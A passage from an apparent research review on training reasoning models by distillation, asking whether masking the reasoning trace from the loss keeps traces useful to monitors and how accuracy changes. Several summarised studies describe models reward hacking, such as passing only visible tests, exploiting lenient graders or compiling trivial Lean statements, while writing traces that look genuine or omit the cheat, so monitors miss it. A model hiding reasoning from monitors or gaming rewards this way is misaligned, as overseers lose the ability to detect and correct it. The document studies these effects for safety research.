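The remaining setting provides weaker evidence about monitoring. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had to factor the derivative of a polynomial, and the penalty applied if its output contained the derivative written out in full. The full derivative then disappeared from the traces as well. But the model could also solve the problem with the product rule, which does not require writing out the derivative, so it may simply not have used the full derivative. The researchers acknowledge that this is an example of training on outputs causing a large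 change in reasoning, not of a model hiding something.

Drori and colleagues propose two mechanisms. One is that the same parameters produce outputs and traces, so a model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start writing safe-looking traces too. The other is that a safe-looking trace makes a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces traces that come before good outputs. The second is the trace term in the derivation above.

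They tested a remedy for each. "Mind & face" uses one model to write the trace and another to write the output, so the two no longer share parameters. Ordinary training adjusts the probability of a trace according to $R - P$, where $R$ is the task reward and $P$ is the penalty. "Reward targeting" uses only $R$ for the trace and applies the penalty only to the output.

In the terminal setting, the two remedies together eliminated the effect on the traces and kept the reward high. In the polynomial setting, they restored most of the missing derivatives at the same reward. In the hint setting, they restored mentions of the hint to roughly the level without a penalty, but the reward fell almost to zero. Each remedy also worked by itself in the hint setting, though it reduced the reward somewhat. The paper's abstract claims that both monitorability and task performance improved, but the researchers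 have said more precisely that the remedies improved monitorability with comparable or better performance in two of the three settings.

Only the mechanism based on shared parameters applies to masked distillation, because masking drops the trace term from the loss. Masking removes more of the pressure on the trace than reward targeting, which still reinforces traces that lead to task success.

In the hint setting, the traces continued to mention the hints under reward targeting alone, even though this method leaves the parameters shared. Sharing parameters may therefore do little harm by itself. But the reward also fell, so the model may not have learned the penalised task well enough for any new behaviour to spread from its outputs to its traces.

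The experiments have another limit. Drori and colleagues found that models left out reasoning they did not need to write down, or claimed to have used one method when they had clearly used another. They say their results are consistent with earlier evidence that models do not seem to obscure reasoning they have to write out to complete a task.

### Silence without a penalty

Traces can also stop revealing misbehaviour when nobody penalises it. Anwar and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning in three environments with flawed rewards. In the first, the model wrote Python programs and could see two of the three tests, so it could earn the reward by writing code that passed only those two. In the second, it answered hard mathematics problems, and the grader accepted any negative number as correct. In the third, it translated mathematical statements into Lean, a language for formal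 proofs. The grader checked only whether the result compiled, so a trivial statement would earn the reward.

The programming and mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the Lean experiments used a related coding model. A separate monitor read the prompt and the trace and judged whether the model was cheating. Some runs rewarded the model only for the task, while others also rewarded it when the monitor judged that it was not cheating.

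| Environment | Reward | Cheating rate | Monitor's accuracy | Accuracy if the monitor never raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Task only | 95.7% | 92.5% | 4.3% |
| Python | Task and monitor | 72.0% | 28.5% | 28.0% |
| Mathematics | Task only | 99.1% | 31.9% | 0.9% |
| Mathematics | Task and monitor | 96.9% | 6.4% | 3.1% |
| Lean | Task only | 85.1% | 16.0% | 14.9% |
| Lean | Task and monitor | 98.4% | 0.8% | 1.6% |

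The last column is 100% minus the cheating rate, which is the accuracy of a monitor that never raises an alarm. It helps in reading the other columns because such a monitor becomes less accurate as the model cheats more, even though it never caught any cheating. In the Python runs with only the task reward, the model cheated almost every time and the monitor usually flagged it. In the mathematics runs, the monitor caught about a third of the cheating. In the Lean runs, it did little better than a monitor that never raised an alarm. Anwar and colleagues read some of the responses from the mathematics and Lean runs and found traces that looked like genuine reasoning, including correct intermediate steps, followed by outputs that exploited the flaw.

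The Lean experiment was repeated with a model from Google's Gemma family. With only the task reward, cheating rose from 5.6% to 83.2%, and the monitor's accuracy fell from 73.5% to 17.1%.

Anwar and colleagues describe this as obfuscation without any optimisation pressure against the trace, which is true in the sense that the reward did not depend on the monitor. But GRPO, the method they used, normally applies the reward for an output to every token in the response. The trace term was therefore probably still present, and training could reinforce any innocent-looking trace that came before a successful cheat. The experiment does not show whether the obfuscation would still occur if no update used the trace tokens.

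A teacher might still cheat without mentioning it even if its developer never showed its traces to a grader. Training a student on that teacher's whole responses would pass on both the cheating and the habit of not mentioning it. Masking the traces from the loss would still pass on the cheating, because the cheating is in the visible part of the response.

### How a masked trace can still change

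The trace and the visible tokens still share parameters after masking. Zhang and colleagues measured the cosine between the update from the trace tokens and the update from the visible tokens. The cosine is 1 when two updates point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The median was 0.007, and 86% of turns had a value between −0.1 and 0.1. So on average, a small update from the visible tokens moves the student neither towards nor away from the teacher's preferences about the trace.

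The traces can still change in ways the teacher's scores neither favour nor oppose. In Muted Distillation, the traces became much shorter over a full training run even though they carried no loss. These gradients also came from saved turns on only 32 prompts, and a training run adds up the effects of many steps.

Shorter traces may be less useful to a monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B with a reward for short traces. A judge scored how complete and readable the traces were, from 0 to 4. After 200 steps, the average score had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 on a set of difficult science questions, and by smaller amounts on two other tests. The reward targeted length directly, so traces that get shorter as a side effect may lose a different amount of information.

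An agent reads the visible text from earlier turns before it writes its next trace, so training that changes this text can also change later traces. They may leave out plans that more detailed prose has already stated, or take on the tone of more guarded prose. Mind & face would not prevent this, because the model that writes the traces would still read what the other model had written.

A developer could at least remove the effect of shared parameters by having an untrained copy of the student write the traces and a trained copy write the visible part. This would mean running two models, and the results in the hint setting suggest it could reduce performance.

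### When the visible part stops depending on the trace

Even if a student's traces do not change at all, they may become worse evidence of what it is about to do. This is a particular worry with a blind teacher, because its probabilities do not depend on the student's trace. The student's loss is therefore zero only if

$$\pi_S(a \mid x, z) = \pi_T(a \mid x, \varnothing) \quad \text{for every trace } z$$

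The trace does not appear on the right-hand side, so the loss, taken literally, trains the student to choose the same actions with the same probabilities regardless of what it has written in its trace.

In the earlier example, the agent works out that it needs the 1948 file. A blind teacher might give that file a probability of 20%, and it would give the same 20% if the trace had pointed to the 1952 file. Training would therefore push the student to open the 1948 file too rarely when the trace points to it and too often when the trace points to the 1952 file. A teacher that reads the trace would be more likely to favour the file the trace points to, and so to reward the student for acting on its reasoning.

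A result from Anwar and colleagues shows why this matters for monitoring. Let $Y$ be some property of the output, such as whether it cheats. Let $\delta$ be the improvement in accuracy that an ideal monitor gets from reading the trace as well as the prompt. They prove that

$$\delta \le \sqrt{2\, I(Y; z \mid x)} \le \sqrt{2\, I(a; z \mid x)}$$

where $I(a; z \mid x)$ is the conditional mutual information, a measure of how much the trace tells us about the visible part beyond what the prompt already does. If the visible part no longer depends on the trace, this is zero, and so is $\delta$. The reverse does not hold, because a trace can be informative about the output without revealing the property the monitor is looking for.

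A teacher's bad habits could make the problem worse. If a teacher that is not given the trace tends to edit failing tests, the loss makes the student more likely to do the same, even after a trace that plans to fix the code itself. No part of the loss trains the trace to mention the edit. A teacher given the plan might assign the edit a lower probability.

All of this is inferred from the form of the loss. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much the visible part depended on the trace, and nobody else appears to have done so under a blind teacher. The effect may also be smaller in practice. Zhang and colleagues found that blind and reading teachers mostly push the visible part in similar directions. A small student may also need to reason in its trace before it can work out what the blind teacher would do. In that case, the trace would still help explain the action, and it could help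 a real monitor that would struggle to predict the action from the prompt.

Anwar and colleagues' method of estimating mutual information would provide a fairly direct test. The developer has the student write $n$ responses to the same prompt, and then compares how probable each visible part is after its own trace with how probable it is on average after all $n$ traces:

$$\hat{I}_i = \log \pi_S(a_i \mid x, z_i) - \log \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi_S(a_i \mid x, z_k) \right)$$

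If there are four responses and a visible part has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after each of the others, the estimate is $\log(0.8/0.35) \approx 0.83$, where 0.35 is the mean of the four probabilities. If its probability is the same after all four traces, the estimate is zero. To compare visible parts of different lengths, the researchers divide the estimate by the number of tokens. A developer could train one student with a blind teacher and another with a teacher that reads the trace, then compare the students' average estimates on the same prompts. A clearly lower average for the blind teacher's student would support the worry.

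## Accuracy when the student learns from the teacher's traces

Offline distillation is the easiest setting for measuring how much accuracy students lose when the loss excludes the trace, because a developer can train several students on the same texts and change only the loss mask. Chen and colleagues compared six masks this way. They wanted to make training cheaper and did not study monitoring, but the two masks that excluded the trace produced the least accurate students.

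### Six choices of loss mask

The students were Qwen3 base models, which have had pretraining but no fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The teachers were the finished Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. The six-way comparison paired a 4-billion-parameter student with each teacher, and an 8-billion-parameter student with the larger teacher.

Chen and colleagues trained their students on two datasets, 40,000 examples from OpenThoughts and 8,000 from Bespoke-Stratos, both covering mathematics, code and science. They tested the students on the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students. Each student attempted every problem 64 times, and its score was the average share of correct attempts. With that many attempts, luck in any one answer has little effect on the score, but a year's AIME has only 30 problems,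 so each is worth more than three percentage points.

In all six versions the student read the whole text.

| Tokens in the loss | Average number per OpenThoughts example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 469 | Lowest |
| Prompt and answer | 585 | Slightly higher |
| Trace | 1,910 | Close to the full loss |
| Trace and answer | 2,379 | Close to the full loss |
| Prompt and trace | 2,027 | Close to the full loss |
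| Everything | 2,498 | 23% to 34%, depending on the pair and the test |

The paper shows the six-way scores as a bar chart and gives exact figures only for the full loss. With that loss and the OpenThoughts texts, the 4-billion-parameter student scored 23.4% on AIME 2024 and 24.1% on AIME 2025 with the larger teacher, and 24.3% and 24.2% with the smaller one. The 8-billion-parameter student scored 33.5% and 28.5%. Masking the trace lowered these scores, a drop that Chen and colleagues call "drastic".

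This comparison has 36 reported training runs, one for each combination of mask, pair and set of texts, so the small differences among the four masks that include the trace could be chance. The gap between those four and the other two is more reliable, because it appeared with every pair and on both tests.

### Why the answer teaches so little

The trace usually contains the answer already, so a loss on the answer alone mainly trains the student to restate a conclusion it has just read. Chen and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 check 100 examples each from OpenThoughts and Bespoke-Stratos. It found that the trace contained everything of substance in the answer in 89% and 93% of examples, respectively. The exceptions were mostly open-ended questions about science or code. The final result in the answer matched the one in the trace in 100% of the OpenThoughts examples and 99% of the Bespoke-Stratos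 ones.

At test time there is no teacher's trace to read, and the student has to write its own. Its chance of getting a problem right is

$$P(\text{correct} \mid x) = \sum_z \pi_S(z \mid x)\, P_S(\text{correct} \mid x, z)$$

where the first factor is the probability that the student writes the trace $z$ and the second is the probability that it then answers correctly. With the trace masked, the loss directly trains only the second factor, and only for traces that the teacher wrote.

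Suppose a student writes a sound trace for 10% of problems, gives the right answer after 80% of those traces, and always fails otherwise. Its accuracy is 8%. Answering correctly after every sound trace would raise this to only 10%. If training on traces instead raised the share of sound traces to 30%, and the student still answered correctly after 80% of them, accuracy would be 24%.

Any indirect effect of the answer tokens on the traces was evidently too weak to turn a base model into a good reasoner.

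The choice of tokens to train on seems to matter more than their number. The answer has only about a quarter as many tokens as the trace, but Chen and colleagues average the loss over the tokens included in it, so each answer token carried about five times as much weight in the answer-only runs as in the full ones. They also trained students on only the opening part of each text, in steps of 10%, and looked for the point where adding more text stopped helping much. In four of twelve combinations of pair, texts and test, that point came at 20%, which is about as many tokens as the answer has, and most of those tokens belong to the trace.

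A further test separated the two parts of the loss, one that trains the student to copy the actual next token and one that trains it to match the teacher's probabilities. In this test, the 4-billion-parameter student learned from the smaller teacher on the full Bespoke-Stratos texts.

| Loss on the full text | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying only | 18.2% | 20.0% |
| Copying and matching probabilities equally | 19.8% | 21.9% |
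| Matching probabilities only | 13.0% | 11.3% |

Removing the teacher's probabilities from the loss lowered accuracy by less than two points, while removing the copying term lowered it by seven to eleven. This may be partly because the teacher was scoring text that DeepSeek-R1 had written. Either way, the copying term contributes most to accuracy and also trains the student to reproduce the traces' exact wording, so a developer could not remove much of the training pressure on the trace by dropping one part of the loss without a large drop in accuracy.

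### Training on the first half of each text

The truncation experiment is nearly the reverse of trace exclusion, because the first half of an average OpenThoughts example is nearly all trace. Students trained on first halves scored about 91% as high as students trained on full texts, averaged over three pairs, five sets of texts and both tests. Using first halves also cut training time, memory and computation by about half each.

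The average covers a wide range:

| Texts | Teacher and student | Test | Full texts | First halves | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThoughts | 8 billion, 4 billion | AIME 2025 | 24.2% | 23.9% | 99% |
| OpenThoughts | 32 billion, 8 billion | AIME 2024 | 33.5% | 32.2% | 96% |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 32 billion, 8 billion | AIME 2025 | 26.8% | 23.3% | 87% |
| Sky-T1 | 8 billion, 4 billion | AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 17.6% | 75% |

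These percentages are shares of the final score, not of the improvement from training. Suppose an untrained student scored 10%, training on full texts raised that to 20%, and training on first halves raised it to 18%. Training on first halves would then keep 90% of the score but only 80% of the gain.

GPT-5.1 also marked the point where each trace first derived the correct answer. On average, this came between 41% and 56% of the way through the text, depending on the set. The text before that point consists of interpreting the question, trying out ideas and correcting mistakes. In many examples, most of the text after it is checking, tidying up the algebra and restating the answer. A student trained on the first half therefore gets most of the work that leads to a solution.

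Training on the second half instead gave much lower scores. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because cutting off the first half also removes the question and leaves the student to learn from text that begins mid-argument. Chen and colleagues give this missing context as one reason for the higher training loss on second halves.

*Long-Chain Reasoning Distillation via Adaptive Prefix Alignment* (2026) trains the student on only the opening of each teacher trace. A program splits the trace into sentences and uses binary search to look for the shortest opening that is sufficient. The direct training pressure then falls on the part of the trace where a model decides how to approach a problem, which may be the part a monitor most needs to read.

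### How far the result reaches

The masking result is strong evidence only about teaching a base model to reason. A student that already writes good traces has less need to learn reasoning from the teacher. For example, *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* starts with models that already reason and applies a loss to the answer, with the aim of leaving their reasoning process unchanged. A developer could also fine-tune a base model on traces first and exclude them only from later distillation, but the initial fine-tuning would put direct pressure on the traces.

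The student's size also matters. In the truncation experiment, Chen and colleagues included base students with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. Their AIME scores stayed close to those of untrained models, however much of each text they learned from. Excluding the trace could hardly have lowered these students' accuracy much, because distillation with the trace had not helped them.

The texts were short by the standards of reasoning models. To save memory, the researchers kept only examples under about 4,000 tokens, which removed nearly two thirds of OpenThoughts. Masking longer traces would probably leave out an even larger share of the teacher's guidance.

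Answers also add more to the trace in some texts than in others. In the Sky-T1 set, which a different model wrote, the trace covered the whole answer in only 73% of sampled examples, and the final results agreed in 91%. One problem asks for the sum of the three numbers in a ratio. The trace stops at 47, but the answer continues the calculation and gets 54. A student might learn more from a loss on the answer in texts like these, but Chen and colleagues did not run the six masks on Sky-T1. The same might be true when an agent's trace outlines a change to a program and its visible output contains the code.

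All of their tests were in mathematics, and they leave other kinds of reasoning to future work. AIME problems are also close to the extreme case of tasks that require a model to work something out before answering. Older research suggests that training on reasoning can help in a quite different way on tasks that don't require this.

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, studied the earlier practice of fine-tuning a small student on the correct label for a question together with a large model's rationale, a written explanation of its reasoning. The rationale usually came before the label, but students consistently did better when it came after. Shuffling the tokens of these post-label rationales did not remove the benefit, and a few key tokens helped as much as the full text.

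A student trained in this order gives its label before the rationale, so writing the rationale cannot help it reach the label. The loss on the rationale must have improved the labels by changing parameters that the student uses for both. If reasoning models behaved like this, a developer could gain much of the accuracy without training the student's readable reasoning, by placing a few key words from the trace after the answer. That seems unlikely to work for competition mathematics, where a small model usually cannot state the answer before working it out.

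### Traces written to fit a known answer

Including the trace in the loss helps only if the teacher's traces are worth copying. Developers often sample several traces for each problem and train on the ones that end in the correct answer. When none does, they commonly show the model the correct answer and ask it to write a trace that reaches it. These traces also pass the check for a correct answer.

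Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, measured how much training on traces written with the answer in view can reduce accuracy. They had the finished Qwen3-8B write traces for 935 mathematics problems, once from the problem alone and once with the answer in view. They kept only correct traces and trained a separate copy of the same model on each set. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the copy trained on traces written from the problem alone scored 95.1%, almost the same as the original model's 95.2%. The copy trained on traces written with the answer in view scored 78.9%.

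| Test | Ordinary traces | Traces written with the answer in view | Difference before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 95.4% | 90.5% | 4.9 |
| MATH-500, easiest problems | 95.3% | 95.3% | 0.0 |
| MATH-500, all problems | 95.1% | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7% | 44.4% | 27.2 |

There was no such drop in accuracy on the easiest mathematics problems or on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, where a model can pick an option without deriving it. This suggests that the quality of the traces in the distillation loss matters most when the student has to work out the answer. Excluding traces may also reduce accuracy less on tasks that need little working out, but the masking experiment cannot settle this because it used only AIME.

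A model that can see the answer tends to state it early and then justify it. Lee and colleagues found that 47% of traces written with the answer visible gave it within the first fifth, compared with 27% of ordinary traces. Students partly learned this habit. On new problems with no answer supplied, the student trained on answer-visible traces stated its answer early 49% of the time, compared with 37% for the student trained on ordinary traces. Most of the accuracy loss came from the traces that gave the answer early. The penalty for training on them was 16.9 points larger than for training on the rest.

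In the notation used above, an ordinary trace comes from $\pi(z \mid x)$, while these come from $\pi(z \mid x, a^*)$, where $a^*$ is the correct answer. The student has only $x$ at test time, so it has learned to write traces that depend on information it no longer has. It trained on shorter traces than the other student but wrote longer ones, and it gave no usable answer within the token limit on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the other student. The shorter training traces were not the cause, since a student trained on ordinary traces cut to the same length still scored 95.0%.

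Most of the harm came from the instruction to write towards the answer. When the prompt still showed the answer but told the model to derive the result before stating it, the penalty fell from 16.2 points to 4.3. Two more neutral instructions reduced it to 1.3 and 0.7. Lee and colleagues also found the problem in eight models from four families. On average, it also appeared when they trained a smaller model on a larger model's traces.

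For a student that already reasons, copying poor traces can therefore be much worse than not training on traces at all. Masking the traces would have avoided training these students directly on backward justifications, although Lee and colleagues did not try it. It would not have made the examples useful, because the visible answer is even easier to predict when it already appears early in the trace. They did not measure monitorability either. But a monitor is likely to learn less about how the model reached a conclusion if the trace only justifies one the model already had, and a developer who checks only for correct answers would not notice the difference.

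### A student's trace with another model's answer

A developer could avoid the teacher's traces by putting the student's own trace in the context and training the student on another model's answer. This removes the mismatch between the traces the student reads in training and those it writes afterwards, but accuracy has fallen where the other model's answer contradicted the trace. In those cases, the loss trains the student to give answers that conflict with its own reasoning, and a blind teacher's scores may do the same.

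## Accuracy when the student writes its own traces

Excluding the trace from the loss can reduce accuracy much less in on-policy distillation. The most direct evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who trained agents to do two kinds of office work. For their smallest student, applying the loss only to the visible part of the response kept 86% of the gain from distillation on one kind of task and all of it on the other. When they also used a blind teacher, that student did better than one trained on the whole response. They aimed to stop distillation from making agents long-winded and did not study monitoring.

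### The office tasks

The students were Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 397-billion-parameter model from the same family. All of them already wrote traces before the experiment.

OfficeQA Pro consists of questions about the U.S. Treasury Bulletins, a collection of about 89,000 pages. The agent has 120 turns to search the files with typed commands, do any necessary calculations and submit an answer. Zhang and colleagues trained on 113 easier questions and tested on 133 harder ones.

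SpreadsheetBench takes its tasks from Excel help forums. The agent sees one workbook and has to write a program that makes the requested change. The program must also work on versions of the workbook with different data, so the agent can't just type in the right values. The students trained on 502 of these tasks and were tested on 400 others, with up to 50 turns for each.

Each student attempted every test task eight times, and its score is the average share of attempts that succeeded.

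### What exclusion cost the smallest student

These are the scores of the 4-billion-parameter student at the end of training. The share of the gain is the trained student's improvement over the untrained student, divided by the improvement from standard distillation. For the mask alone on OfficeQA Pro, the share is $(32.0 - 13.2)/(35.0 - 13.2) \approx 0.86$.

| Tokens in the loss | Teacher reads the trace | OfficeQA Pro | Share of the gain | SpreadsheetBench | Share of the gain |
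|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 13.2% | – | 30.9% | – |
| Trace and visible part | Yes | 35.0% | 100% | 55.5% | 100% |
| Visible part | Yes | 32.0% | 86% | 55.5% | 100% |
| Visible part | No | 37.7% | 112% | 60.3% | 120% |
| Trace | Yes | 30.9% | 81% | 57.9% | 110% |

Masking the trace lowered the score on OfficeQA Pro by three points, equivalent to four of the 133 questions, but did not lower it on SpreadsheetBench. With only one result for each method, the three-point drop could easily be due to chance.

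The last row helps explain why leaving the trace out of the loss reduced accuracy so little. Training on the trace alone also produced most of the gain from training on both the trace and the visible part, or a larger gain. On OfficeQA Pro, the gains from training on each part alone add up to 36.5 points, but training on both gained only 21.8. The student apparently learned much the same thing from either part, so it didn't need to train on both.

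On-policy distillation with the trace masked also beat ordinary imitation on both tests. When Zhang and colleagues instead fine-tuned a copy of the student on the teacher's own attempts, it scored 30.1% and 49.8%.

This differs sharply from the offline result in competition mathematics, where the masks that excluded the trace produced the least accurate students. Those students were base models that had not yet learned to reason, and they were trained on answers that followed another model's traces. Their visible answers also mostly repeated the trace. An agent's visible output contains its searches, calculations and programs, and an agent that learns to search better has better material to reason about in its next trace. Neither experiment shows which of these differences matters most.

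Some of the gain may also have little to do with reasoning. The software around the agent accepts exactly one command per turn in a fixed format, and a response in any other format wastes the turn. A student could learn to avoid formatting mistakes from the visible tokens alone.

### Training on less of the visible part

To protect an agent's explanations, a developer might also leave its prose out of the loss and train only on the commands. Zhang and colleagues tried this, along with changes to what the two models read.

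| In the teacher's context | Student keeps its trace | Tokens in the loss | OfficeQA Pro | SpreadsheetBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's trace | Yes | Command | 28.8% | 55.2% |
| Empty block | Yes | Command | 33.6% | 50.3% |
| Empty block | No | Command | 32.4% | 52.1% |
| Trace written by the teacher | Yes | Visible part | 25.1% | 49.8% |
| Student's trace | Yes | Opening of the response | 32.1% | 56.7% |

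With a teacher that read the trace, leaving the prose out of the loss lowered accuracy by a further 3.2 points on OfficeQA Pro and 0.3 on SpreadsheetBench. With a blind teacher, the drops were 4.1 and 10.0 points. They may be larger because a blind teacher can read the student's reasons for a command only in the prose. The student with a blind teacher and a loss on commands alone still kept 94% of the standard gain on OfficeQA Pro and 79% on SpreadsheetBench. A developer could therefore avoid putting direct pressure on any of the agent's explanations and still get most of the benefit of distillation on these tasks.

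Scores were lowest in the experiment when the teacher wrote its own trace before scoring the visible part. The teacher's reasoning might lead to a different next step from the one the student chose, which would make it a poor basis for judging the student's command.

In the last row, the loss covers the first 130 tokens of each response on OfficeQA Pro and the first 280 on SpreadsheetBench. Each response begins with the trace, so this is not a form of trace exclusion.

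### Why a blind teacher might do better

One reason Zhang and colleagues give for the blind teacher's advantage is that the trace accounts for most of each update in standard distillation. The trace's gradient is much larger than the visible part's and nearly at right angles to it, so the gradient of the full loss has a median cosine of only 0.15 with the gradient under a blind teacher. They think the trace outweighs the useful signal about the agent's actions rather than canceling it.

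They also found that much of the trace is padding, which they define as tokens where the student's log-probability is within 0.05 of the teacher's. After standard distillation, padding grew from 157 to 271 tokens a turn, while the other trace tokens stayed at around 100. The loss on a padding token is close to zero, so the student can add more of them while barely raising the loss.

The other reason is that a teacher that has read the student's trace corrects the student's actions less and tends to prolong the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues had the teacher continue a student's trace from various points, up to three quarters of the way through. The more of the student's trace the teacher had read, the longer the whole trace became.

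The arm that only masked the trace tests the first reason. If the main problem were that the trace outweighed the visible part in the loss, removing it should have raised accuracy. But accuracy fell on one test and didn't change on the other. The blind teacher's advantage must therefore depend on hiding the trace from the teacher.

But hiding the trace from the teacher did not change the updates very much. For the same visible tokens, the gradients with and without the trace in the teacher's context had a median cosine similarity of 0.83, and the gradient without it was only 16% larger. Small differences could add up over more than a hundred steps, but these measurements come from single turns and can't show whether they did.

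The student trained only on traces improved a great deal on the task, even though the trace's gradient is at a right angle to the visible part's.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the students' actions became more like the teacher's. At each visible token, they compared the student's 16 most likely next tokens with the teacher's. With the blind teacher, the overlap on OfficeQA Pro rose from 56.3% to 64.5%. With standard distillation, it rose only from 57.6% to 58.4% on OfficeQA Pro and fell from 58.7% to 55.5% on SpreadsheetBench. However, they compared each student with the version of the teacher that had trained it, so they tested the blind teacher's student on what it had been trained to do.

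A simpler explanation is that the standard student more often used up its turns or its context before finishing. On OfficeQA Pro, this ended 12.6% of its attempts, compared with 1.3% for the blind teacher's student. If about a quarter of those extra failures would otherwise have been successes, that would account for the whole 2.7-point difference between the two students. It can't account for the whole difference on SpreadsheetBench, where the gap in such attempts was 4.4 points and the gap in accuracy was 4.8. Zhang and colleagues also warn that many of these attempts would have failed anyway. In the most extreme case, the standard student wrote 244,000 tokens and kept returning to the same table, while the other student gave a wrong answer after 101,000.

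### Larger students and other tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested masking by itself only on the 4-billion-parameter student. For the larger students, they compared standard distillation with the blind teacher, with mixed results. The table gives each student's best score during training and its final score.

| Test | Student | Standard, best | Blind teacher, best | Standard, end | Blind teacher, end |
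|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA Pro | 4 billion | 35.2% | 39.1% | 35.0% | 37.7% |
| OfficeQA Pro | 9 billion | 39.1% | 40.2% | 38.9% | 35.3% |
| OfficeQA Pro | 27 billion | 50.5% | 53.9% | 46.6% | 42.7% |
| SpreadsheetBench | 4 billion | 57.4% | 61.3% | 55.5% | 60.3% |
| SpreadsheetBench | 9 billion | 62.8% | 66.9% | 62.8% | 65.3% |
| SpreadsheetBench | 27 billion | 76.5% | 78.8% | 74.3% | 78.8% |

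On SpreadsheetBench, the blind teacher's students scored higher at every size. On OfficeQA Pro, the two larger students finished almost four points behind. The largest student reached its best score after 20 of the 139 steps, when it was more accurate than its teacher, and then lost 11 points. A developer could try to stop training at the peak, but would need a separate set of questions to find it. The best scores in the table were chosen using the test itself, which makes both methods look better than they would in practice.

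Zhang and colleagues do not explain the decline. A blind teacher's loss pushes the student towards choosing the same actions whatever it has written in its trace, and a larger student probably has more useful reasoning to lose. This could explain why the larger students declined more steeply on OfficeQA Pro, but nobody has tested it. The largest student wrote slightly more as its performance fell, producing 23,400 tokens per attempt when its accuracy peaked and 25,300 at the end.

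In JobBench, a third set of tasks, the student produces professional documents such as reports and spreadsheets, and a language model grades them. The 4-billion-parameter student's score rose from 0.285 to 0.355 with the blind teacher and to 0.354 with standard distillation. The 9-billion-parameter student scored slightly lower with the blind teacher (0.385) than with standard distillation (0.403), though the confidence intervals overlapped.

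The smallest student's advantage did carry over to harder tasks it hadn't trained on. On a second version of OfficeQA Pro, with new questions about different documents, it scored 15.1% with the blind teacher, 10.8% with standard distillation and 8.2% untrained. On a harder spreadsheet test, it got 37.6% of the target cells right with the blind teacher, 34.8% with standard distillation and 26.4% untrained.

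All of the study's confidence intervals cover variation across tasks but not across training seeds, the random choices that make two runs of the same method turn out differently. The gaps between the standard and blind-teacher students are mostly under five points in either direction, so repeating the experiment could reverse some of them. The improvement over the untrained student is much larger, so the claim that a small agent can learn most of what it needs without a loss on its trace is safer than any ranking of the two teachers.

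### Adding a reward

A developer who can check answers automatically may also want to use reinforcement learning. With a reward for correct results and no teacher, the 4-billion-parameter student scored 42.4% on OfficeQA Pro and 57.7% on SpreadsheetBench. Adding the blind teacher's loss lowered the OfficeQA Pro score to 40.6% and raised the SpreadsheetBench score to 64.6%. Each result comes from a single run, and the runs with a reward used eight times as many attempts per training step as distillation alone.

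The combination gave the best spreadsheet score for a student of this size, but it may bring back the pressure on the trace that masking removed. Zhang and colleagues restricted the teacher's signal to the visible part, but the reward signal normally reaches the trace as well. Developers who use both methods would need to mask the trace in both losses to keep it free of direct pressure.

### Where the student put its explanations

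The blind teacher's student moved most of its explanations out of the trace and into its visible prose. These are the average lengths per turn at the end of training on OfficeQA Pro, excluding turns in which the student never closed its trace.

| Part of the turn | Standard distillation | Blind teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | 540 tokens | 98 tokens |
| Prose | 6 tokens | 267 tokens |
| Command | 83 tokens | 130 tokens |

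The trace made up 86% of the turn for the student trained with standard distillation and 20% for the student trained with the blind teacher. Part of this gap is because standard distillation lengthened the traces. The untrained student wrote roughly 260 trace tokens per turn on the training questions, so the blind teacher probably shortened the trace by a little more than half.

One pair of turns shows the change. Both students were searching the 1948 bulletins for monthly trust account expenditures. The standard student wrote a 723-token trace going back over what the question meant, wrote no prose, and ran a broad search for "November" and "December". The other student wrote a 36-token trace noting that its last search had missed the table. It then wrote in its prose that it had seen promising column headings at a particular line, and it opened that part of the file.

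The blind teacher's student used fewer tokens even when it succeeded, so it wasn't simply giving up sooner. On tasks that both students had solved at least once, Zhang and colleagues found that its successful attempts used 52% fewer tokens than the other student's on OfficeQA Pro and 51% fewer on SpreadsheetBench. On spreadsheet tasks that both solved all eight times, the two students took almost the same number of steps, but the blind teacher's student averaged 4,000 tokens and the other averaged 6,300.

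It is less clear why the traces became shorter when no part of the loss covered them. Zhang and colleagues point out that the explanation ended up where the teacher could see and correct it. A teacher with an empty thinking block can reason only in its visible text, so it probably favours some prose before a command, and the student learns to write it. That explains the longer prose, but the shorter traces must come from some indirect effect, either because the parameters are shared or because the student reads its own earlier prose before it writes the next trace.

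Masking alone probably had a smaller effect. Zhang and colleagues give no trace lengths for that student, but its total output on OfficeQA Pro was 26,800 tokens per attempt, compared with 24,400 for the untrained student, 36,000 after standard distillation and 15,600 with the blind teacher. It also wrote more than the untrained student on SpreadsheetBench. A developer who wants to exclude the trace from the loss and keep it near its original length might therefore prefer a teacher that reads it.

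The move matters for monitoring because the new prose is under direct pressure from the teacher, while the trace that it replaced was not.

### Other agents

*ToolOPD* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also left the trace out of the distillation loss, applying it only to the tokens of each action. One stated purpose was to preserve the student's own way of reasoning. The students were Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model already trained with reinforcement learning. The method also gives an action more weight if a lesson drawn from the finished attempt changes the teacher's assessment of it in the right direction.

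They tested the parts of the method on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that an agent carries out through text.

| Training of the smaller student | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 14.8% |
| With distillation on actions, equally weighted | 53.9% |
| With the full method | 59.4% |

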